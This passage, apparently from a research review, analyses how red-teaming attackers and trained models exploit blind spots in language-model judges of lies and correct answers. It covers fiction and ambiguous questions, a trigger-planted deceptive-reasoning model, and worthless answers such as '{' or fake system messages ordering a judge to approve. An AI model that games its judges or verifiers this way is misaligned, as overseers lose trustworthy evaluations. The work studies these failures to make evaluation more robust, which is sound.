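| Third round | 84.4% | 7.7% |
| All rounds combined | 85.2% | 7.3% |

When the researchers pooled 25 attempts from each of the three rounds, the success rate within 75 attempts reached 93%. They took this as a sign that different strategies work for different misconceptions. That may be true, but tripling the number of attempts would raise the rate even without new strategies, and they don't report a single attacker's success rate over 75 attempts for comparison.

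Most of the success came before preference training, which added only 3.5 percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training pushed the attacker towards the judge's errors. It is more useful for seeing how repeated attempts affect the success rate.

Suppose the target never supports a misconception, and the judge wrongly flags a fixed share f of its replies. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

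| Replies wrongly flagged | Apparent success within 25 attempts | Apparent success within 75 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 53% |
| 2% | 40% | 78% |
| 5% | 72% | 98% |

If a judge wrongly counted 7.4% of replies as successes, the success rate within 25 attempts would be about 85%, even though all of those successes would be false. A target that really supported misconceptions in 7.4% of its replies would produce the same figure with a perfect judge, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the published successes were false.

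In practice, the judge's errors are not independent. If it misreads replies about vampires but not replies about veins, its false positives will cluster on a few rubrics and inflate the total by less than the table shows. The 93% figure is evidence of some clustering, of either real successes or false ones, because a uniform 7.4% chance per attempt would have produced more than 99% within 75 attempts. Varied prompts increase the inflation, because 25 different prompts give the judge many chances to make a mistake, while 25 near-copies of one prompt give it roughly one.

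### The bullfighter and the vampire

Both prompts printed in the paper come from the attacker trained with DPO alone, and the replies are shortened to show the supposed hallucination.

In the first, the misconception is that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The attacker asked about matadors' tactics and the visual and auditory cues they use to provoke the bull. The target described a large red and yellow cape and claimed that its movement and colour are designed to stimulate the bull's instinct to chase and attack.

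This statement is at least partly false, because bulls respond to the cape's movement, not its colour. The reply matches the rubric less closely than it appears to, since it doesn't single out red or mention anger. But it would still give a reader roughly the misconception that the rubric describes, so the judge's "yes" seems reasonable.

The target's reply looks more like a repetition of something common in its training data than a deliberate lie. One could test this by asking the target directly, in several neutral wordings, whether bulls react to red. If it consistently said no, the bullfighting reply would at least contradict its usual answer, though it could still be a careless mistake. If it said yes, there would be no reason to suspect a lie. Li and colleagues report no such check, and they didn't need one because they were looking for factual inaccuracies.

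In the second example, the misconception is that a vampire's bite will turn you into a vampire. The attacker's prompt begins with the number 155, as if taken from a numbered list, and continues in the first person. The narrator has been bitten, feels their blood "being rewritten from the inside out" and fears what they are becoming. The target replies in the same style that the transformation is beginning and that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva alters the victim's DNA.

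The target's reply is most naturally read as the continuation of a piece of fiction. Nearly all of it is false if taken literally, but a storyteller who describes a vampire's bite is not claiming that vampires exist. On this reading, the target neither lied nor made a sincere false statement. Fiction can fool lie-detecting judges in many other settings too, but here the wording of the rubric is enough to explain the result. The judge arguably applied the rubric correctly, because within the story the reply does support the answer that a bite turns you into a vampire, and the rubric did not require the judge to check whether the target was presenting that claim as true.

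The reply could also be read less charitably, because the prompt never says that it is fiction, and a delusional user might write something similar and take the reply seriously. A developer could reasonably want to know that the target plays along. But that would be a failure to recognise a vulnerable user, not a case of holding or spreading a misconception about vampires, and it would need a different fix. Asking the target whether any of this was real would help to separate the two readings, but the experiment allowed only one prompt and one reply.

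So one of the two examples is a plausible false statement, the other probably isn't, and neither is shown to be a lie. We can't estimate from two chosen examples what share of the 85% falls into each group, and the paper reports no human labels for the flagged replies that would let us do so.

### Would tools and databases fix the judge?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed some reward hacking (a term that includes judge exploitation) against language-model judges in their results, but they don't say which results were affected. They call for a systematic study and for more robust verifiers, perhaps with access to tools or external databases. They expect the problem to be smaller in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

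They had already tried to limit the problem in their work on harmful requests. The basic reward there was for making the target begin its reply with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", so they added a second Llama judge to check that the rest was actually harmful. That judge's instructions include the example of a reply that promises to explain how to make a bomb but then gives a cake recipe, which should score 2 out of 10.

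A database would help with some false positives, particularly if the judge had to decide what was true. It would do little for the vampire reply, because confirming that vampires don't exist would make the judge more confident that the reply was false. To avoid the error, the judge would have to recognise that the target was telling a story, which would require the prompt and a rubric that covered sincerity. A database might help more with the bullfighting example, since it could separate the true claim about movement from the false one about colour.

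### Transluce's later investigators

Transluce has since moved towards rarer failures and more realistic prompts. According to *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown presents partner organisations, one such project used attackers trained by reinforcement learning to test open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In these tests, some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

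If the target almost never produces the behaviour the attacker is trained to elicit, nearly every attempt earns no reward, and the reward doesn't show which prompts came closest. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target's replies satisfy a written criterion. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a 2025 talk by Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann, explains that the method samples from a separate proposal model to give a smoother reward.

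A standard bound of this type shows why that helps. Let s(y) be the judge's score for reply y, m(y|x) the probability that the target gives this reply to prompt x, and q(y) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Then

log(average score for prompt x) ≥ average of [log s(y) + log m(y|x) − log q(y)]

where the average on the right is over replies from the proposal model. Suppose the proposal model always writes the same reply, which the judge scores as 1. One prompt gives the target a 0.1% chance of producing it, and another gives it a 1% chance. Twenty-five samples from the target would usually contain no success for either prompt, but the bound is ten times higher for the second (on the probability scale), so the attacker can learn to prefer it.

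This resembles the earlier two-stage method, in which one model wrote a reply and another made the target more likely to produce it. It has the same weakness, because the bound applies to the judge's score. If the judge gives full marks to a vampire story, a mathematically valid bound will show only that the target tends to tell such stories.

Realistic prompts offer some protection, because a false reply has fewer innocent explanations when the prompt reads like a sincere question from a user. Li and colleagues favoured fluent prompts by rewarding text to which the target assigned high probability, but this did not rule out the vampire prompt, which is fluent. The talk also describes preliminary work that varies features of a scenario in a controlled way to see how each affects the target's behaviour. Applying this to the vampire prompt could show whether the target still makes the false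 claim once the first-person drama is removed.

To reduce the judge's errors, Transluce has concentrated on improving the rubric. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* presents Docent, a tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour into an explicit decision procedure that human experts can criticise. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used similar procedures to build a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, including misinformation and misrepresentation of the model's own actions. They found that automated search often exploited gaps in a rubric, especially when the behaviour was hard to elicit. For example, their first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful.

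To close such gaps, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found while the judge was using a draft rubric. Where the judge disagreed, a language model revised the rubric, and the process continued until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the labels. This tests the judge better than ordinary conversations would, because the person sees the examples that the search found to exploit, but it can't reveal gaps that the search hasn't reached yet.

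Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and the rates ranged from about 1% to nearly every reply. These rates are more informative than a single success within 25 attempts, and they expose flags that were flukes. But a judge that misclassifies a certain kind of reply will do so each time, so a systematic false positive can have a high and stable rate. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six targets, so errors common to judge and target could still affect the results for that model, except where the human labels corrected them.

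## Ambiguous questions, fiction and other prompts that make an honest answer look like a lie

The attackers described so far were rewarded for false statements. Researchers who build lie-detection benchmarks and contests have the harder task of judging whether a model said something it believes to be false. They did not train attackers against their judges, but the judges already make mistakes on prompts that nobody optimized. The researchers also deliberately exclude certain kinds of prompt, which an attacker that writes its own prompts could reintroduce.

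### How a benchmark and a contest judge lies

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 language models by asking for each model's belief separately from its statements under pressure. Each of their 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with one open value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The researchers give the target a human-written pressure prompt in which telling the truth would conflict with another aim. They then start a fresh conversation, instruct the target only to be a helpful assistant, and ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. A judge model reads every reply and identifies its position on the proposition. A reply that only reports what "some people say" counts as no answer. If the neutral replies disagree, the target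 counts as having no belief and can't be scored as lying. If they agree, a program compares them with the reply under pressure and scores a mismatch as a lie.

Ren and colleagues split the task this way because judges were unreliable when asked directly whether a statement matched a belief. To test the result, they labelled the judge's steps by hand for 150 examples, and the final verdicts from their labels matched those from the judge's 86.4% of the time. That figure doesn't separate missed lies from honest replies scored as lies. The comparison also tests only how well the judge reads, because the human labellers applied the same rule as the program. If the rule misclassifies some kind of reply, both verdicts will be wrong in the same way.

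As a further check, the researchers asked GPT-4o about its own replies, using prompts meant to remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasive replies, its self-reports matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

In July 2026, 19 teams entered lie detectors in the contest, Aletheia's Quest. Its main organiser was Cadenza Labs, a group that studies lie detection. The rules in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and they measure belief by the answers the model gives consistently, including when it is under no pressure to lie. A team from the research group EleutherAI led for most of the month and later published a retrospective.

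EleutherAI's judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, was much smaller than the target models. It first answered the user's question without seeing the target's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging. Finally, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time to cancel any bias toward either position.

The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it cleared) was 83%, and 76% on the harder of the two validation sets. The team had tried around 290 variants and used the leaderboard for feedback, so the score on new data may well be lower. The judge's instructions also define a reply as deceptive if it contains a single confident false claim, which can include an honest mistake. EleutherAI itself questions how far this counts as lie detection.

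### One question with two honest answers

Suppose a chatbot has read a company's accounts, which show sales of $40 million and costs of $45 million. A user who has been asking about sales says, "Did the company make money last year?" The chatbot answers, "Yes, about $40 million." The conversation turns to whether the company can afford a dividend, and the user asks again, "So did the company make money last year?" This time the chatbot answers, "No, it lost $5 million."

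Both answers are honest, because the chatbot took "make money" to mean revenue the first time and profit the second. But a judge that looks for contradictions finds a yes and a no to the same question and flags a lie. The amounts in the replies explain the difference, but the judge wouldn't have them if it reduced each reply to yes or no, or if the chatbot had answered in one word.

One could try to clear the chatbot of lying by asking what it had meant by "make money" each time and checking both figures against the accounts. Even then, its first answer was misleading if it knew that an investor would take "yes" to mean a profit. That would not be a lie on the traditional definition, because the chatbot believed what it stated, but a developer would still want to know about it.

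MASK mostly avoids such questions. Its propositions are specific, and the lead authors reviewed nearly every example by hand. An attacker's prompts earn a reward without this kind of review.

### Role-play and fiction

Ren and colleagues also tried to exclude obvious role-play, but Smith and colleagues argue that some of it remained. In one MASK prompt, the target plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The instructions describe a security incident, and the President then asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro narrated itself snapping to attention and assured him that everything was safe. MASK would score this answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the instructions, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing a scene.

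When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped the character it had been given. This is some evidence that Gemini wasn't trying to deceive the user, since a deceptive model would have a reason to stay in character. It isn't conclusive, because the question itself may draw the model's attention to the fiction.

The contest's definition makes this problem worse, because a statement can count as a lie even if the speaker doesn't intend the listener to believe it. In EleutherAI's example, a model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then places the city in Luxembourg. The definition counts this as a lie, although anyone who reads the whole reply knows what the model thinks. Sarcasm would count too, and so might the vampire story that Li and colleagues'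 attacker elicited. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the contest's call for datasets, even lists role-play among the reasons for lying that researchers could explore.

Some tests hide evidence that would show the target wasn't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro judge transcripts that included the target's chain of thought, but removed the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) so that the judge couldn't see any order to lie. Removing it makes the test fairer, but if the system prompt asked the target to play a fictional character, the judge could learn this only from the target's reasoning or the rest of the conversation.

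Other researchers deliberately count role-play as lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to play characters such as a staunch flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They labelled a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. They concede that these aren't clear examples of deception, but point out that users see the same false content either way. This labelling rule is reasonable for filtering false content, but it would let an attacker earn rewards just by assigning the target a deluded character.

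Von Klinski and colleagues used these replies to test probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They measured how often each probe rated a true answer as more honest than a false one, where 50% is chance. One probe, designed by Cooney and colleagues, reads the activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?". It rated the true answer as more honest 90% of the time when each answer came after the instructions that had produced it, but only 33% of the time when both answers came after the character's instructions.

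One likely cause is that many probes had learned to react to disobedience, and a true answer disobeys an instruction to play a flat-earther. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule, for instance by using round brackets instead of the requested square ones, and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance. Cundy and Gleave's detector had done well when the target played characters, but here it rated the correct answer as more honest only 3% of the time. An attacker rewarded by such a probe might earn its reward just by asking easy questions with formatting rules that the target tends to break.

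### Premises that the target accepts

Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can change what a model believes, based partly on an experiment in which they told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it, which didn't happen when they only told it to pretend.

More ordinary premises could change a target's beliefs too. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the head of a company resigned this morning and asks for a note to staff. The chatbot can't check this, and writes that she has resigned. In a fresh conversation, it says she is still in charge. If the user invented the resignation, the note is false, but the chatbot only trusted the user. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts with phrases like "new evidence suggests".

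The natural way to clear the chatbot of lying is to repeat the question in the original conversation, worded several ways. If it says every time that she has resigned, it has probably accepted the premise. But Smith and colleagues point out that a model keeping up a lie would also answer consistently, so the result is only suggestive. The transcript adds some evidence that the chatbot was honest, because it shows that the claim came from the user.

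### Requested persuasion and restrictive instructions

A student asks for a speech arguing that the Earth is flat, as an exercise in rhetoric. The target writes one, confidently asserting claims it would reject if asked neutrally. A judge looking for a gap between statement and belief finds a large one, but the target isn't trying to deceive anybody. The student knows the speech is one-sided, having asked for it to be.

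Some MASK prompts deliberately ask for false text, such as disinformation. The user may know the truth while other readers do not. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the examples rather than checking each reply for it. This is reasonable for a false press statement that a person has reviewed, but it would misclassify the student's speech. The relevant evidence is who will read the text, whether those readers will know its purpose, and what the target says when the user asks for its own view.

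Restrictive instructions can also make an open refusal look like a lie. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of a dataset from Liars' Bench, the collection of lies on which the contest built. The prompt asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, warned that a correct answer would help the user to make a biological weapon, and allowed only a single letter in reply. A wrong letter from a model that knows the answer looks like a lie. But Gemma 3 27B often went on to explain that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hardly hiding anything. A judge that extracted only the letter would miss this. (The dataset's makers have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.)

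### Facts on which the judge is out of date

EleutherAI's judge answers each question itself, so it substitutes its own knowledge for the target's. To test how much this matters, the team chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer. This was honest only for the questions Gemma couldn't answer.

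Three different judge models rated a false denial as more deceptive than an honest one between 66% and 76% of the time, even though the replies contained no evidence of which was which. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, at about 82%, because the judge's knowledge overlapped heavily with the target's.

An attacker could look for questions on which the target and the judge have different information. Recent events are an obvious candidate, though EleutherAI didn't test them. If the target's training data extends a year further than the judge's, the target may correctly name a new prime minister while the judge is confident that the old one is still in office. The judge would then flag a true answer as a confident falsehood. If the judge is the more recent model, it may flag an honest but outdated answer. Judges in the contest had no internet access,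 so they couldn't look up the facts.

A dated news report would show which answer is true, and the target's training cut-off would show whether its training data could have included that answer. MASK is less prone to this error because its judge compares the target's answers with one another and doesn't need the correct one.

### Text that makes no claim

The GPT-3 experiment showed that a judge may call text false even when the text makes no claim, and that a "neither" label doesn't always prevent this. EleutherAI's judge would have to turn such text into a list of factual claims, so if it wrongly read a claim into a poem, that claim could count against the target.

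Some newer judges have a similar third option. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as truthful, deceptive or ambiguous using facts supplied with the prompt, which also reduce the risk from outdated knowledge. Whichever labels the judge has, a simple way to check a flag is to ask someone to write down the claim that is supposed to be a lie, and if they can't, the flag was wrong.

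*DecepChain* (2025) offers some evidence from training, although its model wrote answers and not prompts for another model. The researchers trained the model to produce plausible reasoning that led to a wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. Their reward checked only the final answer, and the model often learned to produce patterns that the check counted as wrong but that wouldn't have deceived a human reader. Adding a few handwritten rules about what a response had to look like largely solved the problem. Those rules worked because the reasoning had a known format, but honest replies in open conversation are too varied for them.

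### How an attacker could exploit the belief check

A belief check catches some of these errors. For instance, an honest mistake usually appears in the neutral answers too. But the check depends on the target having a stable answer, and an attacker can look for questions on which it has none.

Suppose the target has no settled view on a yes-or-no question and says "yes" with probability p each time, whatever the setting. It isn't lying, because it has no firm belief to contradict. If the check requires k neutral answers to agree, the probability that it scores a lie is

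pᵏ(1 − p) + (1 − p)ᵏp

The first term is the chance that every neutral answer is "yes" and the reply under pressure is "no". The second term is the chance of the reverse.

Ren and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts the target as lying if any of ten replies to the same pressure prompt contradicts its belief. On this score, GPT-4o's rate of lying rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Some of that increase could be real lies that a single attempt missed, but repeated attempts also give a target with no settled belief more chances to contradict itself. The table shows how often a target that never lies would be scored as lying if its answers were independent and the neutral answers were collected only once.

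| Neutral answers that must agree | "Yes" half the time, one reply | "Yes" half the time, ten replies | "Yes" nine times in ten, one reply | "Yes" nine times in ten, ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 18% | 69% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 7.4% | 48% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 38% |

If the neutral question is asked only once, inconsistency is easily mistaken for lying. Requiring five matching neutral answers removes most of this error when the target is evenly split between answers. It works less well when the target usually gives the same answer. The neutral answers then often match by chance, and at least one of the ten replies is likely to differ from them. Asking the neutral question twenty times would reduce the error in such cases from 38% to about 8%.

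Extra samples don't help with the question about the company, however. With no context, the target may always take "make money" to mean profit and say no. After a conversation about sales, it may always take the phrase to mean revenue and say yes. The answers given without context all agree, so the check counts every yes as a lie. An attacker would therefore get much more reward from questions whose meaning depends on context than from questions the target answers inconsistently.

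A better check would be to ask the target, in the original conversation, what it had meant. The target would then be asked about that precise meaning in a neutral setting, for example whether the company's sales exceeded its costs. This would clear an honest target, but a dishonest one could use the follow-up to invent an innocent meaning.

A more basic limit, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), is that a training objective based only on a model's behaviour can't directly reward exactly the answers the model believes. A belief check adds more behaviour to compare, but it still has to infer the belief. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity in building tests for lie detectors, since researchers must already have some way to detect a lie before they can show that a model secretly believes something else. Cooney's team used the chain of thought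 to verify beliefs in models they had trained to hide things. Their chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on those models, partly because they had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

### Evidence from training

No published work appears to have used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a judge of lying in the strict sense. The idea that an attacker would learn to exploit ambiguous questions is therefore inferred from the errors that judges make. The closest experiments, by Casper and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, deal with false statements. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a newer training loop with interchangeable judges, but the judges it lists as examples score things such as policy violations, missed personal data and unnecessary refusals. Cooney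 and colleagues say they did not put their detectors under direct adversarial pressure, and they regard doing so as an important next step.

One result suggests that false positives may be harder to produce than the errors above imply. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrote lies to sound truthful and truths to sound deceptive. With adversarial instructions, its first attempt succeeded for 53.8% of the lies but for none of the truths. Plain paraphrasing succeeded for 0.8% of the truths. If lie-detecting judges behave similarly, an attacker may gain very little by changing the style of an honest answer. But an attacker also chooses the question, the context and the target's role, which this experiment left unchanged.

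## Predicting which blind spots of a judge a trained model will exploit

A judge of lies may mishandle ambiguous questions, fiction and outdated facts, but an attacker has to come across a blind spot before it can exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether one can predict before training which blind spot a model will exploit first. The trained models wrote answers to maths problems, and the judges decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. The experiment involved no lies and no attacker, but it is still relevant to attackers because the judges were real language models with blind spots that nobody had planted.

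### Judges that accept "{" as a correct answer

The researchers tried 14 kinds of worthless answer on seven judges. Some were lone symbols such as "{", or only the words "Thought process:". Others claimed to be correct without showing any work, or imitated a system message ordering the judge to approve the answer. They recorded how often each judge accepted each kind across 471 problems.

The six judges whose accuracy the researchers measured scored between 93% and 99% on ordinary answers. Yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest judge, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. Only xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for checking answers, was nearly immune.

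### Measuring exposure before training

Lyu and colleagues reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step. With 256 answers per step,

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

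The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself, with only 19 of its 174,760 answers showing any of the 14 patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the model so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

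They then sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems, recorded the exposures, and trained the models for 300 steps with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

### How well the predictions did

The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. Ten more runs tested the predictions under harder conditions. In four of these, a rule blocked one pattern. In the other six, the researchers added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data, chosen so that exposure and a single factor would predict different ones. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first.

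| | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Model's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Only two patterns added | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the model first exploited a pattern that had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. These 12 runs started from only three versions of the model, so they are not 12 fully independent tests. The six two-pattern runs are stronger evidence because each started from its own version.

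The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether it would be exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B scored 98% and was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 93% and was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one on 13%.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, from about 140 at an exposure of 2 to about 70 at an exposure of 4. In the main runs, exploitation never began for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In the two-pattern runs, it began at about two-thirds of the step the formula predicted, which was still within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

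### Where the predictions failed

The one wrong prediction came from a run in which a rule blocked the strongest pattern. Exposure predicted that the model would first exploit answers that imitated a system message, but it first exploited a false claim of authority, which ranked third. The judge accepted the fake system messages 30% of the time and the model's average answer 26% of the time. Training favours answers that do better than average, so the fake messages had almost no advantage.

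A better score therefore subtracts the average acceptance rate from the pattern's own rate before multiplying by frequency. Lyu and colleagues tried a version of this, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. But it would not have corrected the failed prediction, because the pattern that eventually dominated ranked second.

Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers show the first pattern, the average reward is high, so only a pattern with an even higher acceptance rate can spread.

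On easy problems no pattern took off at all, even with exposures as high as 9.4. The training method compared the eight answers that the model gave to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives a weight of about 1.9. On easy ones they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. A worthless answer that fools the judge therefore counts for much more when the model rarely earns a reward honestly. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.)

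A target that rarely lies is the attacker's equivalent of a hard problem. If only one prompt in a group of eight gets a flag, and that flag is false, this kind of training strongly reinforces that prompt. The result supports the earlier argument that attackers exploit the judge more as the target becomes more honest.

### Why a small, common blind spot can win

The example below uses invented numbers and applies exposure to an attacker that writes 256 prompts per step. As before, the judge flags 13.5% of replies to ordinary questions. It flags 30% of honest replies to ambiguous questions and 90% of honest replies to requests for fiction, but the attacker rarely asks for fiction. The last two columns show where training would end up, according to Korbak and colleagues' formula, under a stronger and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

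| Kind of prompt | Share at the start | Replies flagged | Flags per step at the start | Final share, β = 0.2 | Final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9% | 13.5% | 33 | 87% | 29% |
| Ambiguous | 4% | 30% | 3.1 | 8% | 6% |
| Fiction | 0.1% | 90% | 0.23 | 4% | 64% |

The judge is three times as likely to flag a story as it is to flag an honest answer to an ambiguous question. Because fiction is rare at the start, though, ambiguous questions get about 13 times as many flags and are likely to spread first. They remain more common than fiction under the stronger penalty, but under the weaker one fiction eventually overtakes them because its reward is higher.

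The later takeovers in the maths experiment, which used no penalty, went in the same direction. But a rare pattern can disappear before training reaches the end point in the table. In one of the two-pattern runs, the pattern the judge accepted more often disappeared from the model's answers, and the other kept its lead to the end.

The size of the reward matters at the start too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, concludes that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It describes an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which a checker wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers with a particular trigger. With the trigger "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the extra reward was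 too small.

How soon a model finds a blind spot also depends partly on how closely the behavior it rewards resembles ordinary good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge of answer quality by adding a bonus whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular phrase. They then trained a model on health questions and instruction-following tasks. The model began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs, and never did in the other two.

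On the health questions, kindly phrases were about as common in good replies as in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, and the model began exploiting it only at step 460. This is probably because training on good replies also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. A larger bonus sped up discovery, but features that seldom accompanied good work still took longer to discover. These findings are tentative because there were only six successful runs.

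Role-play may be a feature of this kind for an attacker that looks for lies. Giving the target a role could draw out some real lies, so training would make role-play more common. The attacker would then also collect more fiction that the judge mistakes for lying.

These results don't establish a level of exposure that is safe in every training run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the point where it cheated in half its answers. Sampling more answers per task made models reach that point sooner, and putting easy tasks before hard ones made the cheating worse. These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within the same run, where such settings are the same for every pattern. But Lyu and colleagues' threshold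 of 1.92 probably applies only to their own settings.

### An optimiser that learned the judge's vocabulary

Exposure assumes that a model finds a blind spot by chance. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives a possible exception. He reports on systems in commercial use in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best, without training any weights. In one task, the second model looked for faults in contracts and explained each one, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers.

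The judge gave a lot of weight to certain stock terms and had failed a correct explanation for lacking the expected phrase. According to Wahi, the optimiser detected this preference and instructed the model to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding faults.

Counting how often the original model wrote that preamble would probably have given no warning. An optimiser that can see which answers failed may work out what the judge prefers and produce it directly. An attacker that reasons about the judge before writing a prompt might do the same. Wahi's figures come from single runs with one family of models, and he doesn't say how many cases the rise is based on.

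His report also shows how misleading a judge's own test score can be. In a separate project, he tuned a judge to rate code quality from 1 to 5. Its ratings exactly matched those of human engineers 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

If the full set includes the original 15 repositories, and agreement on those was still 80%, the judge matched the labels on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because a model calibrated against the engineers labeled those 39. Even so, tuning had raised agreement on the full set by only three repositories, from 46.3%. That improvement came when Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score, after rewriting the judge's scoring guide had not helped.

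### Testing a deception judge in advance

A developer could estimate exposure for a judge of lies, but this would be harder than in maths, where an answer key settles whether an answer is right. The developer would need replies known to be honest for each kind of misleading prompt, and would record how often the judge flags them. The safest material would be questions whose facts are in the prompt, with replies that people have checked.

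The frequency of each kind of prompt has to be measured in the untrained attacker's output. Lyu and colleagues' sample of 4,000 would be a reasonable start. If a kind of prompt never appears in it, one can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 0.075% of what the attacker writes. The target should answer these prompts too, since an ambiguous question does no harm if the target asks what the user meant. Simple rules were enough to recognise "{" and the other worthless maths answers, but separating ambiguous prompts from clear ones would require people or another fallible model.

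The developer could then rank the blind spots by multiplying each one's frequency by how far its flag rate exceeds the average. This ranking would predict an attacker's first exploit only if the attacker finds blind spots mainly by sampling, the list includes the ones that matter, and the reward is similar to the one Lyu and colleagues used, which had no diversity term. An attacker rewarded for variety might exploit several blind spots at once, so knowing which comes first would matter less.

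Attackers may be more likely to learn to exploit a judge's blind spots than the maths models were. Lyu and colleagues had to add the worthless answers by hand because the model hardly ever wrote them. Ambiguous questions and requests for fiction are normal things to write, so an untrained attacker probably produces them often enough for training to reinforce them, though nobody appears to have measured this.

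Frequency counts would miss a preference like the one Wahi describes, but a direct test could find it. The developer could reword honest replies without changing their content and see whether the judge's verdicts change. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends similar stress tests for the programs that check maths and code, because they can be run before expensive training begins. Such tests should use many more than 15 examples, none of which were used to tune the judge.

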